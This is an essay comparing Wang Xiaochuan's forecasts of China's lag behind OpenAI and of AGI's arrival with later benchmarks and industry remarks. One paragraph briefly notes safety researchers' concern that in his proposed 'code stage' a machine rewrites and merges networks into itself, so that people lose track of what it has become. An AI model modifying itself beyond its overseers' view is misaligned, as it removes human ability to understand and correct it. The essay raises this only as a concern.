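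Wang's original forecast of two to three years was clearly too long for GPT-4. Even on a cautious reading, DeepSeek was well past GPT-4 when it released R1 on 20 January 2025, 21 months after he spoke. R1 scores 139 on Epoch AI's index, and the first GPT-4 scores 126. China probably passed GPT-4 most of a year before R1's release.

He gave one forecast for two models of different generations, and it was about right for GPT-5, perhaps by luck, but much too pessimistic for the other. His two to three years ended between April 2025 and April 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a score of 150, and in December the leading Chinese models scored about 145. If they trailed by the usual seven months, a Chinese model would have matched GPT-5 around March 2026, just inside his limit.

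### Nine months for o1, and what happened

Wang was more specific about o1, which OpenAI first released as o1-preview on 12 September 2024. He told 腾讯新闻《潜望》 that reaching its level might take nine months, or until June 2025, and that something resembling it could appear within one or two months, in China or abroad. He was estimating how long it would take to copy a known result, and he didn't say that Baichuan would do it.

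He thought o1 would be harder to reproduce than GPT-4 but would take less time. It would need about the same computing power, and was harder partly because developers had to find experts to label data and teach the model. But they could now use many open-source projects, and the field had far more money and trained people than when GPT-4 came out. Distilling o1 would make the job easy.

The first imitations came only a week or two after Wang's two months were up. DeepSeek released a preview of R1 on 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1-preview, and Alibaba released its QwQ model a week later, on 27 November according to Turing Post.

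The full match came much sooner than he expected. R1 arrived 130 days after o1-preview. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored 79.8% on the problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and o1 scored 79.2%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 75.7%. These tests used the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released only in December, so by that measure DeepSeek needed less than seven weeks. "Matching" here means roughly equal scores on mathematics, code and science, which is narrower than equality in everything but much broader than a lead in the Chinese language.

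Wang probably overestimated how much expert teaching the method needed. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, by reinforcement learning alone, and it still learned to reason at length. R1 itself started from a few thousand examples. Automatic checking, which Wang had stressed, mattered more than he allowed for in his timetable.

DeepSeek had caught up with o1, but a month before R1 came out, OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3, which scores 147 on Epoch AI's index, over seven points above R1. OpenAI did not release o3 to the public until April 2025, so the lag depends on whether one counts from the announcement or the release. Lee told Reuters in March 2025 that China was now about three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in some specific areas.

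### Copying and going first

At a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026, several leading Chinese developers took a more pessimistic view of the gap than the benchmarks suggested. Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu AI, said of the recent enthusiasm for Chinese open models that "our gap might still be widening", in the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) translates this more mildly as "may not have narrowed". He was talking about the whole industry, and he had reason to sound confident because his own company had listed on the stock market a few days earlier.

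Tang reasoned that China's success with open models makes it look stronger than it is, because most American models are closed. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because outside testers can measure closed models through paid access. His warning is more convincing for unreleased models, which they can't test.

Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, explained how Chinese teams can copy quickly and still stay behind. Once somebody has proved that a method works, he said, they can reproduce it within months and often run it more efficiently. But he said they are much less willing to work on problems like long-term memory, where nobody knows whether a solution exists. He thought OpenAI was the most likely to lead a new paradigm if one emerged by 2027.

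Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, attributed the gap to computing power. He estimated that the United States has ten to a hundred times as much, and said that OpenAI and others use much of it for next-generation research, while Alibaba uses most of its own to serve customers. He gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

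Wang's remarks in September 2024 are consistent with this. Baichuan had set up a reinforcement learning team in 2023, but he conceded that OpenAI was ahead of it. He planned to follow the Americans and look for a breakthrough of his own in medicine. His estimates of 18 and nine months do not predict when a Chinese company might do something that OpenAI then has to copy.

A slogan attributed to Wang, that China is a step slower on ideals and three steps faster on deployment, makes a similar division in more flattering terms. The attribution has no reliable date or occasion, so it is hard to know which products he meant or whether the words are his. The slogan also doesn't give the gap in months. The claim about faster deployment looks wrong for Baichuan's general assistant. Wang had promised a "super application" for around the first quarter of 2024, and the company's chat assistant arrived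 that May, almost 18 months after ChatGPT. The claim fits the AI paediatrician better, since hospitals have put it to use.

### The gap in 2026

Measurements from later in 2026 mostly contradicted Tang, at least for released models. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%.

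In July, Coutures, Drew and Holmes reported in *What the New Kimi K3 Model Really Means* that Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, had topped a coding leaderboard ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The programmer Simon Willison noted that a later Kimi model scored 55 in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's ratings, above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and below only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

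The gap looks smaller as a percentage than in months. In December 2025 the leading Chinese models were about seven points below OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on Epoch AI's index, a difference of less than 5%. But OpenAI's o3, released eight months earlier, had already scored higher than the Chinese models. The index has a margin of error of several points, so both figures are approximate. A gap of 3% or 6% on another benchmark could mean a lag of a few weeks or most of a year, depending on how fast scores are rising.

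HKU Business School tested 37 Chinese and American models available by mid-September 2025. The list included OpenAI's GPT-5, while Baichuan's general model on it, Baichuan4-Turbo, was at least nine months old. Baichuan has since stopped pretraining large general models, according to Turing Post, so the gap between it and OpenAI in general ability will grow unless it builds on other companies' models.

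## When he said AGI would arrive

Wang's dates for AGI are harder to check than his estimates of the gap with OpenAI, which anyone can compare with existing models. One reason is that "arrival" can mean at least three things: that an era has begun in which companies work towards AGI and the public takes the prospect seriously, that a system with general intelligence exists, or that such systems have changed medicine, work or daily life. A laboratory could have such a system years before most hospitals used it.

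There seems to be no surviving record from 2023 or early 2024 of Wang giving a date for AGI. When he launched Baichuan, his estimate of two to three years was for catching up with OpenAI. Tech Buzz China lists a June 2024 panel on AGI with Wang, Moonshot founder Yang Zhilin and other founders, so he did discuss the subject in public before September 2024. He may have given a date there or elsewhere.

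| When he spoke | What Wang said | Meaning of "arrival" | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1's approach shows its results in two or three years, a code stage comes within a few years, and AGI is then near | A system | Late 2020s or early 2030s |
| December 2024 | The AGI era began in 2023 | An era | 2023 |
| December 2024 | AGI is still to come, and medicine will be renewed within five years of its arrival | A system, then its effects | None |
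| December 2025 | The world will enter the AGI era by 2030 | Probably a system | 2030 |
| December 2025 | People and machines will merge deeply within another decade | Effects | 2040 |
| May 2026 | The grand narrative of AGI contains bubbles | None of the three | None |

Several of these remarks circulate in reposts, so it would be unwise to rest much on a single word.

### What the stages of 2024 imply

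When 腾讯新闻《潜望》 asked where o1's ceiling lay, Wang said the approach would probably show its results within two or three years, and compared this with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Counted from September 2024, that means between September 2026 and September 2027. He must have been comparing the size of the improvement, because OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT. But he also likened o1 to GPT-3, which came out a little under three years before GPT-4, so he may have based his estimate on that gap.

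He expected the code stage "within the next few years" and thought AGI would be near once it was complete. He did not say whether he was counting from 2024 or from the end of the first stage. If "a few" means three to five and both stages started in September 2024, the code stage would end between 2027 and 2029. If it starts only once the first stage has shown its results, it would end between 2029 and 2032. AGI would then be "near", which could mean one more year or several.

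The year 2030 fits the first calculation well but is earlier than most of the dates from the second. The two forecasts are compatible, mainly because the 2024 forecast is so loose. Just before he said that AGI would be near, Wang said he expected other new paradigms to appear. He most likely meant that AGI would be near after the code stage, but if it also needs one of those later paradigms, his stages don't imply a date.

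The first stage has gone about as he expected. According to *MiniMax靠什么实现AGI？* (范, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can read a screen, use a mouse and keyboard to operate any program with a graphical interface, and combine reasoning, code and other tools in one long task. OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026, almost exactly two years after Wang spoke. The code stage is less complete.

### Did the forecast move?

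Wang's two remarks of December 2024 are consistent if the AGI era is the period when people are building AGI, and AGI arrives when they succeed. 2023 is then a reasonable start for the era, because Baichuan and other Chinese companies set out to build their own models that year.

A year later, however, he said that the world would enter the AGI era by 2030. He had already said that the era began in 2023, so he must have been using the phrase differently, probably to mean the time when AGI exists or when people use it widely. That makes 2030 the first calendar year he is known to have given for AGI itself. His wording changed between the two Decembers, but his forecast may not have, because he gave no year for AGI in 2024.

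It is also unclear what the five years for medicine would cover. Wang's favourite example of what a large model should become is a doctor, and if a working AI doctor is a good part of what AGI means, building one would not take five more years after AGI arrives. The five years would have to cover something slower, such as persuading hospitals, training staff and settling who is responsible for mistakes. Or he may have had the life model in mind, which would change what doctors know as well as who does the work.

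If AGI arrives in 2030, his rule implies that medicine would be renewed by 2035. But this combines remarks made a year apart, and it holds only if 2030 is when an AGI system first exists. If he meant that AGI would already be in wide use by then, the change in medicine should be well under way before 2030.

Tech Buzz China also quotes Wang, without a date, as saying that 99.99% of people underestimate the change and that large models can be expected to make the world flatter. He gives no deadline and no measure of flatness, so the prediction is hard to disprove.

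### People and machines by 2040

The forecast that people and machines will merge deeply has a deadline, but it is not much easier to test because "merge" is vague. It could mean a physical connection, such as a brain-computer implant. Wang has some background in this area, having started a company for brain and sleep research before Baichuan. Merging could also mean only that people rely on AI so constantly that it is hard to say who did the thinking.

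His description of the AI doctor is closer to the weak sense. He told 腾讯新闻《潜望》 that the doctor might be an app or a hospital terminal, and that people would interact with it through language or vision, as they do with another person. Baichuan's recent work also fits the weak sense. In July 2026 钛媒体 relayed a report that the company was testing Nia Teams, a workplace platform for collaboration between people and AI. The forecast will almost certainly come true by 2040, and has perhaps begun to already, if such collaboration counts as merging. It is a much bolder claim if merging requires implants in ordinary use, and progress in language models is little evidence for that.

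Wang attached no warning of his own to the stages he set out in September 2024. This is a little surprising, because in the code stage, the last step before AGI, a machine writes a neural network and merges it with its own model. Many safety researchers worry about machines changing themselves in this way, because people may lose track of what the system has become. Wang took such worries seriously in others. In the same interview he supposed that OpenAI's directors had dismissed Sam Altman over the safety of a technical advance, and he called them clever and upright people. But he described the code stage only in terms of what the machine would be able to do. He does not seem to have attached a warning to the 2030 date either.

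### The bubbles of 2026

Wang sounded more cautious in May 2026, when he said that the grand narrative of AGI contains bubbles. Founders like him had promoted that narrative, and he had once set out to build China's OpenAI. His remark doesn't retract any earlier claim, because AGI could arrive in 2030 even if investors had paid too much for the companies that promised it. In another remark that year, he described AGI as part of the progress of human civilisation, which suggests that he still thought it mattered but doesn't indicate when he expected it.

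Technical progress is a poor explanation for Wang's cooler tone. Between September 2024 and December 2025, DeepSeek matched o1 and coding agents came into use, which may have made him confident enough to name a year. But models kept improving in 2026, so the technology alone gave him little reason to sound more doubtful. He acknowledged the progress that May, when he said that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had a deep understanding of technology and that Claude's success with code had confirmed Amodei's judgement.

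The company's turn to medicine explains more. By May 2026 Baichuan had been out of the race for general models for a year, while Zhipu and MiniMax had listed on the stock market and Moonshot's valuation had reached $30 billion. 钛媒体 counts Baichuan among the first Chinese model companies to prepare a listing, and one former employee thought it could well have been the first to complete one. Wang said Baichuan could have carried on with general models, but that even a glorious listing would not have reduced the anxiety at all. 钛媒体 found it hard to rule out that he was consoling himself. He may have spoken of "bubbles" for the same reason, since leaving the race is easier to accept if what the others are competing for is overvalued.

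He also had a more respectable reason for doubt, which was the cost of training. 钛媒体 cites a 2024 estimate by Elon Musk that the chips to train GPT-5 might cost over $700 million, or about 5 billion yuan, as much as Baichuan raised in July of that year. An investor who talked to Chinese model companies at the time recalled that their founders had no doubt about AGI but were unsure, to varying degrees, whether a start-up could produce a general model to rival GPT-5. Wang could have thought that AGI was coming but that his company would not build it.

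But the turn to medicine cannot be the whole explanation. Wang announced it in April 2025 and gave the 2030 date eight months later, when Baichuan no longer had general models to promote. If the turn had made him doubt AGI, he should have sounded doubtful by then.

The remaining explanation is that he was speaking to different audiences. In May 2026 Wang was giving interviews around the launch of M4 and the Baixiaoyi app, and it suited him to contrast a working medical product with grand talk. At the end of the year he returned to grand talk at an innovation festival run by the business site Huxiu (虎嗅). According to 虎嗅's *都承认这是当下最大的变革，但对AI不同的态度值得细品* (2026), he opened the closing discussion by describing an intelligent era "centred on AI". The sociologist Zhao Dingxin replied that he more or less disagreed with all of it, and the audience laughed. According to the headline, all the speakers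 agreed that AI is the greatest change of the present, so their disagreement was about what kind of change it is.

Wang returned to grander language within seven months, with no change in Baichuan's business to explain it. This suggests that his emphasis depends a good deal on where he is speaking, though these are only two occasions, and a person can believe in both an AI-centred era and bubbles. The 2030 date is probably best read with this in mind. His expectation is sincere enough, but he has not said what would have to happen by then.

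### 2030 among other forecasts

Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI gave a similar date a year earlier. In December 2024 he said that AGI might take seven years, which points to the end of 2031 (Sun, 2024, *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee*). He defined AGI loosely, saying that AI would one day be able to do more than humans but would not necessarily have to do everything they can.

Like Wang, Lee spoke of fast and slow thinking, and he thought that larger models and longer reasoning together offered a path to AGI. But he was more explicit about what might slow progress. He said that text was running short and that each added chip contributed less, because chips spend a growing share of their time sending data to one another. A company that went from 100,000 chips to 200,000, he said, might get performance closer to that of 100,000. He also pointed out that a model that needs an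 hour to answer is useless for most purposes, however good the answer.

Lee was meanwhile telling 01.AI's researchers not to attempt overambitious AGI experiments, and the company moved from large models to business applications in 2025, as 达摩财经 reported. Like Wang, he expected AGI within the decade or soon after but decided that his own company should work on something else. That combination was sensible for a start-up that could not pay for the largest training runs.

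Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "welcome to the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. 范 thinks the model is beginning to show the high degree of autonomy that AGI implies, but notes that companies define AGI differently. Brockman's remark puts the start of the AGI era in September 2026, well before Wang's deadline, though Wang's own use of the phrase in December 2024 implies that the era began three years before Brockman's date.
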